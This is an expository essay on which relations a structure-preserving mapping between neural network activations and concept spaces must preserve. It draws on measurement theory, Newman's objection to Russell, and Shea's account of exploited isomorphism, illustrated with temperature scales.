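# Which relations must a representation preserve? Structure-preserving mappings between neural activations and concept spaces

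## What it means for a mapping to preserve a relation

A representation stands for something else. A map stands for a country, a column of mercury for the temperature of a room, and a pattern of activity in a brain or an artificial neural network for a colour or a date. Some representations, such as the word "hot", do so by convention alone. Others share a pattern of relations with the things they stand for, as when towns that are close together on the ground are also close together on a map. Philosophers call this structural representation. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, look for the same thing when they ask whether a network represents temperatures in the right order, or at the right distances from one another.

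Preserving order and preserving distance are different requirements, and a mapping can meet one without meeting the other. Maley, in *Structural and Analog Representation*, compares a liquid thermometer with a digital one. A column 74 cm high is taller than one 73 cm high, whereas the display "74" merely differs from the display "73". Both instruments distinguish the temperatures, but only the liquid one has a physical magnitude that rises with the temperature. The claim that a representation shares the structure of its domain is therefore very weak unless it specifies which relations must match.

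### Activations and concepts as spaces

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and for a given input each unit produces one number, its activation. The activations of one layer, listed in a fixed order, form an activation vector. A layer with three units gives vectors such as (0.2, −1.3, 0.7), while a layer of a large language model gives vectors with thousands of entries. A vector with n entries specifies a point in n-dimensional space, just as two coordinates specify a point on a sheet of paper. This space is called the layer's activation space, and each possible pattern of activity in the layer is a point in it.

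A concept space is a domain of values together with the relations among them, whether those relations come from people or from the world. Examples are colours with their similarities, dates with their order, and temperatures with both their order and the differences between them in degrees. Otsuka's *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts* (2024) describes how theorists build a concept space from similarity. They choose the properties that matter, place each object by its value on each property, and compute how different two objects are, for instance by adding up the weighted differences between their values. The result depends heavily on which properties they choose, since two people of similar height may have very different weights.

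Researchers mostly measure similarity in activation space by either straight-line distance or cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It equals the sum of the products of the vectors' corresponding entries, divided by the product of their lengths, so the length of a vector doesn't affect the result.

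Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can rank vectors differently by their similarity to a given vector. The vector (3, 4) is about 1.4 from (4, 3) and 5 from (6, 8), so (4, 3) is closer. But (6, 8) points in the same direction as (3, 4), so its cosine with (3, 4) is 1, while that of (4, 3) is 0.96. Unlike distance, cosine similarity also depends on where the origin is. Subtracting (3, 3) from both (3, 4) and (4, 3) gives (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are still about 1.4 apart, but their cosine is 0 instead of 0.96.

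### The formal definitions

A relational structure is a set of items together with one or more relations that hold among them. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963), which takes the notion from the logician Alfred Tarski, gives two examples. One is the set of living people with the relation "was born before". The other is a set of sounds with a relation that holds among four sounds a, b, c and d when a listener judges the difference in pitch between a and b to be no greater than the difference between c and d. A comparison of distances is thus also a relation, with four places instead of two.

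Two structures with one two-place relation each, R on the first and S on the second, are isomorphic if there is a one-to-one function f from all the items of the first onto all the items of the second such that, for every a and b,

R(a, b) if and only if S(f(a), f(b)).

Isomorphism makes the phrase "same structure" precise. The definition pairs a relation on one side with a relation on the other, and the two can differ. In one of Suppes and Zinnes' examples, the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 under "at most as large as" map to 20, 4, 1, −5 under "at least as large as". The mapping reverses the numerical order, but the structures are still isomorphic because the first relation holds between two numbers exactly when the second holds between their images.

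Requiring a one-to-one mapping is often too strict, since two rods of the same length should get the same number. Suppes and Zinnes drop that requirement and call the resulting mapping a homomorphism, but usage varies. In *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, Rizza (2025) requires only that a homomorphism carry relations over from the items to their images, and reserves "strong homomorphism" for mappings where a relation holds among the items if and only if the corresponding relation holds among their images.

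A mapping that sends every temperature to 0 passes the one-way test, because 0 ≤ 0 holds whenever one temperature is no warmer than another, but it loses all information about warmth. It fails the two-way test, because the images of 100 °C and 1 °C also satisfy 0 ≤ 0, even though 100 °C is warmer than 1 °C.

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, applies the two-way condition to the states inside a brain or a machine. He calls the candidate representations vehicles, so as not to assume from the start that they represent anything. An activation vector is a vehicle in this sense. There is a structural correspondence between a relation V on the vehicles and a relation H on things in the world if and only if some function f maps the vehicles onto the things and, for every pair of vehicles,

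V(v1, v2) if and only if H(f(v1), f(v2)).

Suppose we record an activation vector as a network reads about water at each of four temperatures, 1, 15, 50 and 100 °C. Let f map each vector to its temperature, let V be "lies further along a given line through activation space", and let H be "is warmer than". The condition holds if the vectors have the same order along the line as their temperatures, and a single pair out of order breaks it. The vectors don't have to be warm, because the likeness is between the relations rather than the items. Psychologists therefore call it a second-order isomorphism. Shea also lets two vehicles stand for the same thing. If V holds between those vehicles, H must hold between that thing and itself. "No more than 5 degrees apart" meets this requirement, but "warmer than" doesn't, since nothing is warmer than itself.

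The definition can be satisfied trivially. If we pair the four vectors with the four temperatures at random, and then define V to hold between two vectors exactly when the first one's temperature is warmer than the second's, the condition holds by construction. Suppes and Zinnes noted that every finite empirical structure is isomorphic to some numerical structure if we accept contrived relations among the numbers, so merely exhibiting such a structure matters little. Max Newman had used the same observation as an objection to Bertrand Russell in 1928. The remedy in measurement theory is to choose the relations beforehand. A relation is designated if the investigator names it in advance as one the mapping must preserve.

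### Four temperatures and seven relations

A mapping can preserve some relations between values and change others. The temperatures 1, 15, 50 and 100 °C illustrate this when they are converted to kelvin or degrees Fahrenheit, squared, or replaced by their natural logarithms.

| °C | Kelvin | °F | Square | Logarithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 274.15 | 33.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 288.15 | 59 | 225 | 2.71 |
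| 50 | 323.15 | 122 | 2,500 | 3.91 |
| 100 | 373.15 | 212 | 10,000 | 4.61 |

All four mappings keep the order, and conversion to Fahrenheit also keeps the ratios between gaps. The gaps between neighbours are 14, 35 and 50 degrees Celsius and become 25.2, 63 and 90 degrees Fahrenheit. Each grows by a factor of 1.8, so the middle gap is still 2.5 times the first. The ratios of the values themselves change, since 100/50 is 2 but 212/122 is 1.74. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that, for the same reason, it would be a mistake to call an object at 60 °C twice as hot as one at 30 °C. The zero of the Celsius scale does not mark an absence of temperature.

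The logarithm turns the gaps 14, 35 and 50 into 2.71, 1.20 and 0.69. It preserves the order of the temperatures but reverses the ranking of the gaps, so the widest becomes the narrowest. Squaring the temperatures instead gives gaps of 224, 2,275 and 7,500. This preserves the ranking of all six distances between pairs of temperatures, not just the three between neighbours, but it changes their ratios. The middle gap is now about ten times the first instead of 2.5 times.

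These results can be sorted by relation, from the least demanding kind to the most familiar arithmetic:

| Relation | What has to stay the same | Kelvin | °F | Square | Logarithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | Different temperatures have different images | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Order | The warmer has the larger image | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Neighbourhood | Values arbitrarily close together have images arbitrarily close together, and conversely | yes | yes | yes | yes |
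| Ranking of distances | The wider of two gaps is still the wider | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Distances | Every gap keeps its size | yes | no | no | no |
| Straight lines and parallels | On a single line: the ratios of gaps | yes | yes | no | no |
| Operations such as addition | 50 + 50 = 100 is still true of the images | no | no | no | no |

A mapping preserves neighbourhood if it is one-to-one and continuous in both directions. Mathematicians call such a mapping a homeomorphism. It may stretch the range of temperatures, but it may not tear the range apart or glue two parts of it together. A homeomorphism need not preserve nearest neighbours. Among 1, 15, 50 and 100 degrees Celsius, the nearest temperature to 15 is 1, but after taking logarithms it is 50. The nearest to 50 changes from 15 to 100. Neighbourhood also makes sense where order does not. Hues form a circle, so no hue comes first,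 but orange still lies between red and yellow.

A mapping that preserves the distances between temperatures can either keep their order or reverse it, so the table is not a hierarchy in which each level includes the ones below. For example, subtracting each temperature from 100 gives 99, 85, 50 and 0, which reverses the order but leaves every distance unchanged. Anders Celsius's own scale of 1742 ran this way, with water boiling at 0.

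In more than one dimension, a mapping can also preserve straight lines without preserving which of two points is nearer to a third. Suppose each reading has two coordinates, the temperature in °C and the hour at which it was taken. A reading of 15 °C at hour 0 is 35 units from a reading of 50 °C at hour 0 and 20 units from a reading of 15 °C at hour 20, so the later reading is nearer. If we record the time in minutes instead, the 20 units become 1,200 and the 50 °C reading is nearer, but straight lines stay straight and parallel lines stay parallel. This change is an affine map, a linear map plus a shift. Such a map preserves ratios of distances along any one line, but it need not preserve comparisons between distances in different directions. Activation space has thousands of axes, and a network's units have no common scale, so the same problem applies to neural activations.

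None of the columns preserves addition. A mapping preserves an operation if combining two items and then mapping the result gives the same answer as mapping each item and adding the images. Suppes and Zinnes treat an operation as a relation with three places (a and b together make c), so the earlier definition covers it. Measuring length preserves addition, because the length of two rods laid end to end is the sum of their lengths, whether in metres or feet. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, credit Hermann von Helmholtz with stating in 1887 physically plausible assumptions under which such a homomorphism into the positive numbers exists. Temperatures have no operation that corresponds to laying rods end to end. For example, pouring together two cups of water at 50 °C gives a larger quantity of water at 50 °C.

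The reversal in the logarithm column comes from taking logarithms of these Celsius values, not from warmth itself. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, held that logarithms are proper only on scales with a true zero, and the four temperatures support this. The gaps between the logarithms of the kelvin values are 0.050, 0.115 and 0.144, which preserves the original ranking. With the Fahrenheit values, the middle gap is the widest.

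### Two questions from measurement theory

A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether anyone can measure a sensation, and its 19 members made little progress toward agreement. Stevens then proposed classifying scales by how much one can change their numbers without losing the information they carry. Measurement theorists later framed the problem as two questions about a mapping, which Suppes and Zinnes call the representation problem and the uniqueness problem.

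The representation problem is whether any mapping preserves the designated relations. For a ranking, an explicit recipe can produce such a mapping. Rizza imagines a person who ranks a finite set of items by preference, without ties. The first item considered gets some positive number r. The second gets r + 1/2 if the person prefers it to the first, and r/2 otherwise. An item that falls between two earlier ones gets their average, and so on through the set. The recipe works as long as the preferences have the formal properties of an order. If somebody prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, no assignment of numbers can preserve those preferences, because tea's number would have to be larger than itself.

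The uniqueness problem is to determine which other mappings would preserve the same relations. Rizza's recipe involves arbitrary choices, and any increasing function of its numbers gives the same ranking. Stevens classified scales by their admissible transformations, which are the changes to the numbers that preserve the designated relations. The numbers on football shirts form a nominal scale, which admits any one-to-one substitution. Mineral hardness forms an ordinal scale, which admits any increasing function. Temperatures in degrees Celsius and calendar dates lie on interval scales, which admit multiplication by a positive number and the addition of a constant. Mass and length lie on ratio scales, which admit only the multiplication. Suppes and Zinnes add, among others, a "hyperordinal" scale, between ordinal and interval, whose transformations preserve the ranking of differences, as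 squaring the four temperatures does.

Suppes and Zinnes define a numerical statement as meaningful if and only if every admissible transformation leaves its truth value unchanged. "100 °C is twice 50 °C" is true in Celsius but false in Fahrenheit, so it is not meaningful on an interval scale. "The average of 1 and 100 is higher than 50" is true in Celsius (50.5 against 50), in Fahrenheit (122.9 against 122), and on any other interval scale of temperature. If only the order of the temperatures mattered, taking logarithms would also be admissible. The logarithms of 1 and 100 average 2.30 and the logarithm of 50 is 3.91, so the statement would become false and would not be meaningful.

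Some of Suppes and Zinnes' contemporaries disagreed and wanted to allow only arithmetic that has a physical counterpart. This would rule out averaging temperatures, because no physical operation adds them. Suppes and Zinnes replied that the nature of the physical operations is irrelevant and that only the admissible transformations determine which arithmetic is allowed. They conceded in a footnote that their condition may be necessary but not sufficient. Stevens thought that, strictly speaking, psychologists should not take means of ordinal data, but that the practice often led to fruitful results and banning it would probably do no good.

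Suppes and Zinnes point out that we cannot work out the scale type of a numerical assignment from the numbers alone. Given only 1, 15, 50 and 100, we cannot tell whether the gaps between them mean anything. We have to know which relations among the things measured, and which among the numbers, the assignment was supposed to match. The same is true of activation vectors. Measurement theory also covers mappings into n-dimensional spaces, which *Measurement problems of theory and application* describes as the aim of multidimensional scaling. If a mapping has to preserve only order along a curve in activation space, the curve can be stretched or bent in any way that keeps the order, and the distances between its points carry no information about the concept. If the mapping has to preserve distance, only shifts, rotations and reflections are allowed. These leave unchanged the tables of pairwise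 distances that researchers correlate in representational similarity analysis (RSA), but a shift can change every cosine between vectors.

Measurement theorists themselves also found a limit to how much a relation-preserving mapping can explain. *Foundations of Measurement*, the three-volume work that David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky began to publish in 1971, includes numerical codes that, on Rizza's reading, are not homomorphisms. He argues that a code needs only to let someone recover the empirical facts from it. His toy example is a sea chart with three islands, cut into 35 squares and sent as a string of 35 zeros and ones. The receiver factors 35 into 5 and 7, draws a grid of 5 rows and 7 columns, and marks the squares where the ones fall. This recovers the islands' positions exactly, although squares that touch on the chart may be seven digits apart in the string.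 Interpretability researchers often fit a probe, a small model that reads a property such as temperature from a network's activations. A flexible enough probe could succeed on a code like the one for the islands. That would show that the temperatures are recoverable, but not whether the distances between the activation vectors match the distances between the temperatures.

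## The view that shared structure is enough, and Newman's objection

The receiver of the coded sea chart has to decode it to find the islands, but the chart itself needs no decoding because its layout matches theirs. Some philosophers and psychologists have held that this kind of match, and nothing more, is what makes something a representation. If they are right, we could show that a network's activations represent a concept space just by showing that the two have the same structure.

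### Congruence and correlation

The idea has a long history in theories of truth. The correspondence theory holds that a belief or sentence is true if it corresponds to a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth*, citing George Pitcher (1964) and Richard Kirkham (1992), distinguishes two meanings of "corresponds", correlation and isomorphism (which Kirkham calls congruence). Correlation only pairs each truth with a fact, as a library pairs each shelf mark with a book. Isomorphism also requires the truth and the fact to have corresponding parts arranged in the same way, like a floor plan and a house.

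Bertrand Russell's theory of 1912 is a case of congruence. If Othello believes that Desdemona loves Cassio, Russell takes this belief to be a relation among four things: Othello, Desdemona, loving and Cassio. The belief puts the last three in an order, and it is true if they make up a fact in the same order. Cassio's loving Desdemona would be a different fact with the same constituents. Kirkham, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth, correspondence theory of* (1998), summarizes the theory as the claim that a belief is true if and only if it is a belief that x bears relation R to y, and x does bear R to y.

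Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* (1921) treats a sentence as a picture. Wittgenstein had read about a Paris court where toy cars and dolls stood for the vehicles and people in a road accident. Each toy stood for one thing, and the arrangement of the toys showed how the things were arranged. He claimed this kind of match with the world only for elementary sentences, which contain no logical words. In his view, the word "or" stands for nothing, so nothing in the world has to match it.

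J. L. Austin's 1950 account is the standard example of correlation. For Austin, conventions tie a whole statement to a state of affairs, and the structure of the words needn't mirror the structure of that state of affairs. He thought philosophers who expect it to are projecting the structure of language onto the world.

The best argument for congruence here is that language is systematic. Ten names and five verbs like "loves" give 500 sentences such as "a loves b", if a name can appear twice in a sentence. If each sentence needed its own convention, a speaker would have to learn 500. With congruence, 15 conventions for the words and a rule about word order are enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty for Austin, since no language has a separate convention for every statement.

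However, this kind of congruence depends on correlations between the parts of the sentence and the parts of the fact. "Desdemona loves Cassio" matches a fact only because "loves" already stands for loving and the names already stand for two people. The more ambitious view is that shared structure is enough for representation, without such prior conventions.

### The shapes of US states

Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman (1970) brought this kind of match into psychology in *Second-Order Isomorphism of Internal Representations*. They proposed that the internal representation of Colorado, whatever it is like, should be more similar to the representation of another nearly rectangular state than to that of Florida.

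They tested this with 15 US states, which make 105 pairs. Participants ordered the pairs by how similar the states' shapes were. In one condition participants saw only the states' names and relied on memory, and in the other they saw the outlines. The two orderings agreed closely, and both reflected visible features such as whether a state's borders are straight or irregular.

This is good evidence that people remember shapes in a way that preserves their similarities. But Shepard and Chipman chose the relation, similarity in shape, before they collected any judgements, and they used the states' names to match each remembered shape with its outline. The general claim about structure specifies neither the relation nor the matching. Shepard and Chipman also compared two sets of judgements with each other, not with brain states, so the result is little evidence about which physical relation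 represents the similarity.

Shepard's later work on mental rotation has a similar limit. He and his colleagues used reaction times to show that when people imagine an object turning, they pass through internal states that correspond to the intermediate orientations. Geoffrey Hinton pointed out that this result does not show that the internal states share the object's spatial structure, and noted that Shepard recognised this too.

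A recent experiment similar to the 1970 one uses photographs of natural scenes and sentences that describe them. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2026) reports that people's similarity judgements for the sentences closely match those for the images. The sentence judgements also predicted brain responses to the images in a separate group of people, even when the people judging the sentences hadn't yet seen the images. This goes beyond Shepard and Chipman by comparing judgements with brain activity. The researchers still fixed the pairing in advance, since each sentence was the caption of a particular image.

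### Why structure might be enough

Stephen Palmer (1978), in *Fundamental Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, asked theorists to specify the represented world, the representing world, which aspects of each take part in the representation, and how those aspects correspond. In his examples, lines of different lengths can represent rectangles of different heights, with "longer than" standing for "taller than". Arrows between dots can represent the same relation. We can draw arrows from a to b, from b to c and from c back to a, but line a can't be longer than b, b longer than c, and c longer than a. Palmer called the lines an intrinsic representation, because the representing relation has the same built-in constraints as the relation it represents. With the arrows, someone has to enforce those constraints from outside.

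Chris Swoyer (1991), in *Structural Representation and Surrogative Reasoning*, explains why shared structure is useful. Surrogative reasoning means using a representation to learn about the thing it represents. To find out which of two distant towns is further north, we find their dots on a map, compare the dots, and draw a conclusion about the towns. The last step is valid only if, whenever the dots have the relation on the map, the towns have the corresponding relation on the ground. If a mapping preserved relations only from the world to the map, we could draw the map but learn nothing from it. Shared structure thus explains how a creature can learn about its surroundings from states inside its head.

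In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, Robert Cummins (1996) takes the boldest position, that a representation represents whatever it is isomorphic to. One of his examples is a driverless car steered by a slit in a card, with the slit shaped to match the bends in the road. The slit would have that shape even if no one ever put the card in a car. Cummins thinks a theory of error needs this independence from use. If a card's use determined what it represented, the card would represent whatever path the car took, so even a card that kept steering the car off the road would not be wrong. On his view, the card's structure fixes its content, the car's current task fixes the target, and an error is a mismatch between content and target.

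The distinction between content and target also helps with an old complaint about resemblance. Nelson Goodman observed in *Languages of Art* that a portrait of the Duke of Wellington represents the duke, but the duke doesn't represent the portrait. Isomorphism is symmetric, so the road matches the card just as the card matches the road. Cummins can accept this because the car applies the card, not the road, to a target. But his account still needs structure to determine a content, and Newman's objection applies to that requirement.

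### Newman's objection

Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know the structure of the physical world and nothing else about it. For example, when we hear notes of different pitches, we can infer that their causes form a series ordered by some characteristic, but not what that characteristic is. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, compared this knowledge to what one could tell a blind man about a picture. He found the view attractive but showed that it leaves us with almost no knowledge.

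Newman's argument uses Russell's own definition of "same structure", which is the definition of isomorphism. He illustrates the definition with a group of people, representing each person by a dot on paper and drawing a line between two dots whenever the two people know each other. The drawing and the group have the same structure, although "joined by a line" is nothing like "acquainted with". If A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, and no other pairs are acquainted, the structure is a ring.

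Now take any four people, including four who have never met. Pair them with the four dots of the ring in any way we like. Then define a relation R: two people stand in R exactly when a line joins their dots. R has the pattern of a ring, because we copied the pattern across the pairing. In general, suppose S is a relation on a set B, and g is any one-to-one mapping of a set A onto B. We define

R(a, b) if and only if S(g(a), g(b)).

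A with R then has the same structure as B with S. The only fact we used about the members of A is that there are as many of them as there are members of B.

So the statement "some relation on A has the pattern of S" is true of any collection A of the right size. Russell claimed to know only the pattern and that a relation with that pattern exists. Newman concluded that, on this view, we could learn only how many things the world contains. *Structural Representation Again* (2013), a post on the blog M-Phi, states as a lemma that if a model "represents" the world whenever some relations in the world match it, then it represents any world with at least as many objects as the model has.

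Russell could not answer Newman's objection by calling the unknown relation "causal continuity". If the name just means "whatever relation has this pattern", it adds nothing. If Russell knows something about causal continuity beyond its pattern, then he knows something about the world besides its structure.

In the published text of a letter of 24 April 1928, Russell admitted to Newman that his claim was either false or trivial. Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, contends that a "not" is missing from the letter, and that restoring it changes our understanding of how Russell saw the challenge. Philosophers also disagree about what the objection proves. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, denies that it shows structural knowledge to be uninformative. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings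 of Russell. On the first, we know only that some relations or other fit the theory, which tells us only how many objects there are. On the second, we know a great deal, because we know the pattern that particular relations make, though not which object occupies which place in it.

A researcher who reports that "some relation" among a neural network's activation vectors matches the order of temperatures has reported nothing about the network. If we count every set of ordered pairs as a relation, six vectors have 2³⁶ two-place relations, almost 69 billion. Of these, 720 have the pattern of "warmer than", one for each way of ranking six things. These 720 relations exist for any six vectors, including ones filled with random numbers.

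### Naming the relation in advance

Newman's objection does not apply to a relation that we have designated. Newman himself pointed to this solution when he wrote that the important statements about structure concern "a given, definite, relation".

Suppose we choose a line through activation space and designate "lies further along this line" as the relation that must match "warmer than". Six vectors at different points on the line can be paired with six different temperatures in 6! = 720 ways, and only one of these puts the vectors in order of temperature. If the network's vectors had nothing to do with temperature, they would have a 1 in 720 chance of being in the right order.

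This calculation assumes that something else has fixed the pairing. If we can also choose the pairing, we can sort the vectors and the temperatures and match them in order, which works for any six vectors that have different positions on the line. In an experiment, the text the network was reading determines which temperature goes with which vector. A theory like Cummins' cannot use outside information like this if structure alone is supposed to determine what each state represents.

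Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, goes further and argues that "isomorphic" has no definite meaning until we specify what must be preserved. The whole numbers and the fractions are isomorphic as bare sets, because they can be paired one to one. They are not isomorphic as ordered sets, because there is always another fraction between two fractions but no whole number between 2 and 3. Isaac therefore thinks it is wrong to complain that isomorphisms preserve only the number of items. He is right when the relation has been specified, but his point doesn't help Russell, who said he knew nothing about the relation.

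Designating a relation still leaves some indeterminacy, and how much depends on the relation. Suppose the six vectors and the six values share the relation's pattern. The table shows how many of the 720 possible pairings preserve it.

| Designated relation on six values | Pairings that preserve it |
| --- | --- |
| Differs from | 720 |
| Is on the same side of freezing as (three above, three below) | 72 |
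| Is next to, for hues on a circle | 12 |
| Is next to, for temperatures in a row | 2 |
| Is warmer than | 1 |

The 12 pairings of hues are the six rotations of the colour circle and their six mirror images. If "next to" were the only relation that mattered, we could not tell from the structure whether a vector stood for red or for green. More relations would help us decide. For instance, if people can distinguish more shades between some neighbouring hues than between others, most rotations will no longer preserve the whole structure.

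Naming the relation among the vectors doesn't determine what they represent, even if only one pairing with a given domain preserves that relation. "Further along the line" has the same pattern as "warmer than", "later than" and "louder than", so six vectors in a row match six temperatures, six dates or six sounds equally well.

Designating some relations doesn't protect the others from Newman's objection either. William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman argued in 1985 that the problem returns for scientific theories if we hold only the observable relations fixed. Suppose we replace each theoretical term, such as "electron", with a variable, and claim only that something fits each variable's role in the theory. This claim, called the theory's Ramsey sentence, is true as long as the theory's observable consequences are true and the world has enough objects. The equivalent for a network would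 be to designate how it responds to temperatures and leave the relations among its internal states unspecified.

### Natural relations

Another reply is to restrict which relations count. The pairs related by the R we copied from the ring have nothing in common except that they are on our list. "Is warmer than" seems different, since it picks out a real way in which things differ.

David Lewis developed this idea in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), in reply to Hilary Putnam's generalisation of Newman's argument. Putnam had argued that, given enough objects, we can interpret the words of any consistent theory so that the theory comes out true. Lewis answered that some properties and relations are more natural than others, and so are more eligible to be what our words mean. The most natural ones are those that fundamental physics aims to discover. The longer the chain of definitions needed to get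 from these to another property or relation, the less natural it is.

Newman had considered a version of this reply and rejected it. He tried to separate "real" relations from "fictitious" ones, which hold between certain objects and have no other feature. Champagne (2012) recounts in *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited* that this led Newman to distinguish also between "important" and "trivial" relations. Newman thought it absurd to make importance a basic feature of the world. Lewis was willing to accept something close to that, and much of the disagreement is about whether it is acceptable.

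Naturalness is hard to apply to activation vectors. The relation "warmer than" holds for 15 ordered pairs among six temperatures, so we could define a matching relation among six vectors by listing 15 pairs. Specifying a line through a 4,096-dimensional space takes 4,096 numbers. Judged by length alone, the list looks more natural than the line that a probe finds. The line is preferable for a good reason, which is that it also gives a position to a seventh vector that the list leaves out. This reason concerns prediction rather than fundamental physics.

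A restriction to natural relations would also leave many candidates. Six vectors can be ordered by length or by the activity of any single unit, and they have distances from one another. All of these relations look natural, and they may match different domains. In the debate about scientific theories, *Ramsey equivalence* (2017) is more pessimistic. It argues that the Ramsey sentence is an implausible account of a theory's structure even if we allow only restricted relations, because that account is wrong about which theories have the same structure.

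### Physical relations among vehicles

Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie (2004), in *Notes Toward a Structuralist Theory of Mental Representation*, place the restriction on the representing side by requiring that physical relations among the vehicles match the relations in the domain. The heights of mercury columns satisfy this requirement. So do the bends of the metal strip in a thermostat, since the strip curves further as the room gets warmer. A relation that we define by copying the domain's relation onto the vehicles does not satisfy it, because the vehicles don't stand in that relation by virtue of anything physical about them. The requirement is close to Palmer's intrinsic representation and has the advantage that we can measure physical relations without first deciding what the vehicles represent.

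It rules out Newman's construction but not coincidence. Any six stones can be ordered by weight, length, age or distance from the door. Similarly, each unit in a layer of 4,096 orders six vectors by its activity. If these orders were random and independent, we would expect between five and six units to rank the six temperatures correctly by chance, and the probability that at least one did so would be over 99%.

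Artificial networks raise a further difficulty because most of them run on digital chips. A simple four-bit code stores 7 as 0111 and 8 as 1000, which differ in every digit, while 0 and 8 differ in only one. The stored forms of 0 and 8 are therefore physically more alike than those of 7 and 8. Distances in activation space are distances between numbers, and they need not match the physical differences between the patterns of charge that store those numbers. O'Brien and Opie could answer that 8 behaves as slightly larger than 7 when the circuits add or multiply, so the numerical relation also has a physical basis. But that answer selects a relation by its effects on later processing.

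Shared structure alone also doesn't settle which domain is represented. The bends of the thermostat's strip match the temperatures of its room, but they equally match any other series with the same pattern, such as the temperatures of a room next door that warms up in step. The strip is tied to its own room because the thermostat turns on the heating there. Shea argued in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* that, in general, a structural match must be one the system uses. A similar problem affects mappings between a network's causal workings and an algorithm, because a flexible enough mapping can also produce a match.

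## The view that only relations the system uses count

We could rank the cells in a rat's brain by the exact shade of their cell bodies and pair them with a set of temperatures so that the two orders match. Shade is a physical property, so O'Brien and Opie's requirement does not exclude this match. But processing in the rat's brain is not sensitive to the colour of its cells, as Shea notes, so the match can't help the rat do anything.

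On a stricter view, a relation among vehicles counts only if it is exploited, meaning that it affects later processing and its match with the world helps explain why the system succeeds at some task. Newman's objection has little force against this view, because copying a pattern from the world onto the vehicles paired with it only produces a list of pairs of vehicles, and a brain or network won't usually respond to whether two of its states are on that list.

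### Gallistel's and Shea's accounts

Randy Gallistel proposed an early version of this view in *The Organization of Learning* (1990). He described a functioning isomorphism between a brain process and some aspect of the environment, which lets the animal solve problems about the environment by operating on the brain process. He also wanted the isomorphism to be rich, meaning that many operations on one side correspond to operations on the other. The numbers on football shirts give a poor isomorphism, since we can only use them to check whether the same player did two things, such as scoring and committing a foul.

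Gallistel allowed the correspondence to depend on an interpretive code, as the correspondence between written numerals and masses does. Shea thinks this is too liberal. Suppose a network's activation vectors for 1, 15, 50 and 100 °C are scattered at random, and a later layer reacts to each vector separately, like a look-up table. If the reactions have an order, we can use it to define an order on the vectors. But the vectors would have that order only because of the reactions, so the order couldn't explain how the network produces the reactions. Shea therefore requires the relation between vehicles (here, the vectors) to exist independently of how later processing treats them.

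Shea's own account also requires processing to respond to the relation systematically, so that the relation has the same kind of effect whichever vehicles stand in it. The corresponding relation in the world must matter to the system's tasks, and the match between the two relations must itself explain the system's success, rather than merely accompany another match that explains it. Shea identifies a system's tasks mostly from its history. They are outcomes that the system achieves across varied circumstances and that natural selection, the organism's own survival or learning from feedback has stabilised.

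Shea's main example is how rats find their way. A place cell in the hippocampus fires mostly when the rat is in one location. As the rat explores, the cells for nearby places become linked, so that activity in one tends to set off activity in the other. Before a run, the cells sometimes fire in the order in which the rat will pass through their places. Shea supposes that the rat chooses the route whose sequence finishes soonest. If so, the rat uses co-activation among cells as a stand-in for nearness among places, and it would choose worse routes if the cells for distant places were strongly linked. Even if differences in light level happened to match the pattern of co-activation more accurately than distances do, Shea would still say that the pattern represents distances, because distances explain why one route is better than another.

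Many orderly systems don't meet these conditions. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes, and we can rank the calls to match how high off the ground each predator usually is. But a vervet responds to each call without comparing it with the others. The honeybee's dance is a more surprising case, because the relations between dances systematically mirror the relations between the directions of nectar, yet a bee that follows a dance uses only that dance to decide where to fly. The order is still useful, because a slightly inaccurate dance sends the bee in roughly the right direction. Similarly, if a neural network had similar activation vectors for similar temperatures, this could limit the damage from small errors even if no part of the network compared two vectors.

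Cummins' driverless car uses relations on its card. The car's wheels pull the card along as they turn, so the distance between two bends in the slit determines how far the car drives before it turns again. The card would match the road just as well if the car instead detected its position at every moment and moved the card accordingly, but in Shea's view the car would then no longer be exploiting the distances between bends.

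### A test for whether a system uses a relation

Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski, in *Structural representations* (2017), and Shea suggest a test for whether a system uses an internal relation. It probably does if strengthening the relation's match to an external one makes success more likely and weakening the match makes success less likely. Among candidate matches, Shea considers the best to be the one whose accuracy most affects success.

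Shea applies the test to an experiment by Constantinescu and colleagues (2016), in which people learned to turn one cartoon bird into another by changing the lengths of its legs and neck. The distances between their patterns of brain activity corresponded to the differences between the birds on these two dimensions. The match with both dimensions affects success more than the match with leg length alone. If a bird has 2 cm legs and a 2 cm neck, and the target has the same legs but a 6 cm neck, the birds are 4 cm apart on the two dimensions together but 0 cm apart in leg length. Someone whose brain activity tracked only leg length, however accurately, would find nothing to change. Shea expects the match with the overall size of the picture to have almost no effect. He bases both conclusions on the demands of the task, since the experimenters recorded brain activity but did not alter it.

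To test this properly, we'd have to change the relation while leaving each vehicle paired with the same item. Moving a network's vector for 50 °C closer to its vector for 15 °C changes the distance, but may also make later layers treat 50 °C as 15 °C. If the network then fails, we can't tell whether it needed the distance or only needed to identify each temperature correctly.

Shea calls the test rough and admits that it may sometimes be of little practical use. It can also give the wrong answer about beliefs. Facchin's *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* mentions research on optimism bias, which suggests that people sometimes do better when they overestimate their prospects. Making an optimistic belief more accurate could then make success less likely, even though the belief is clearly a representation.

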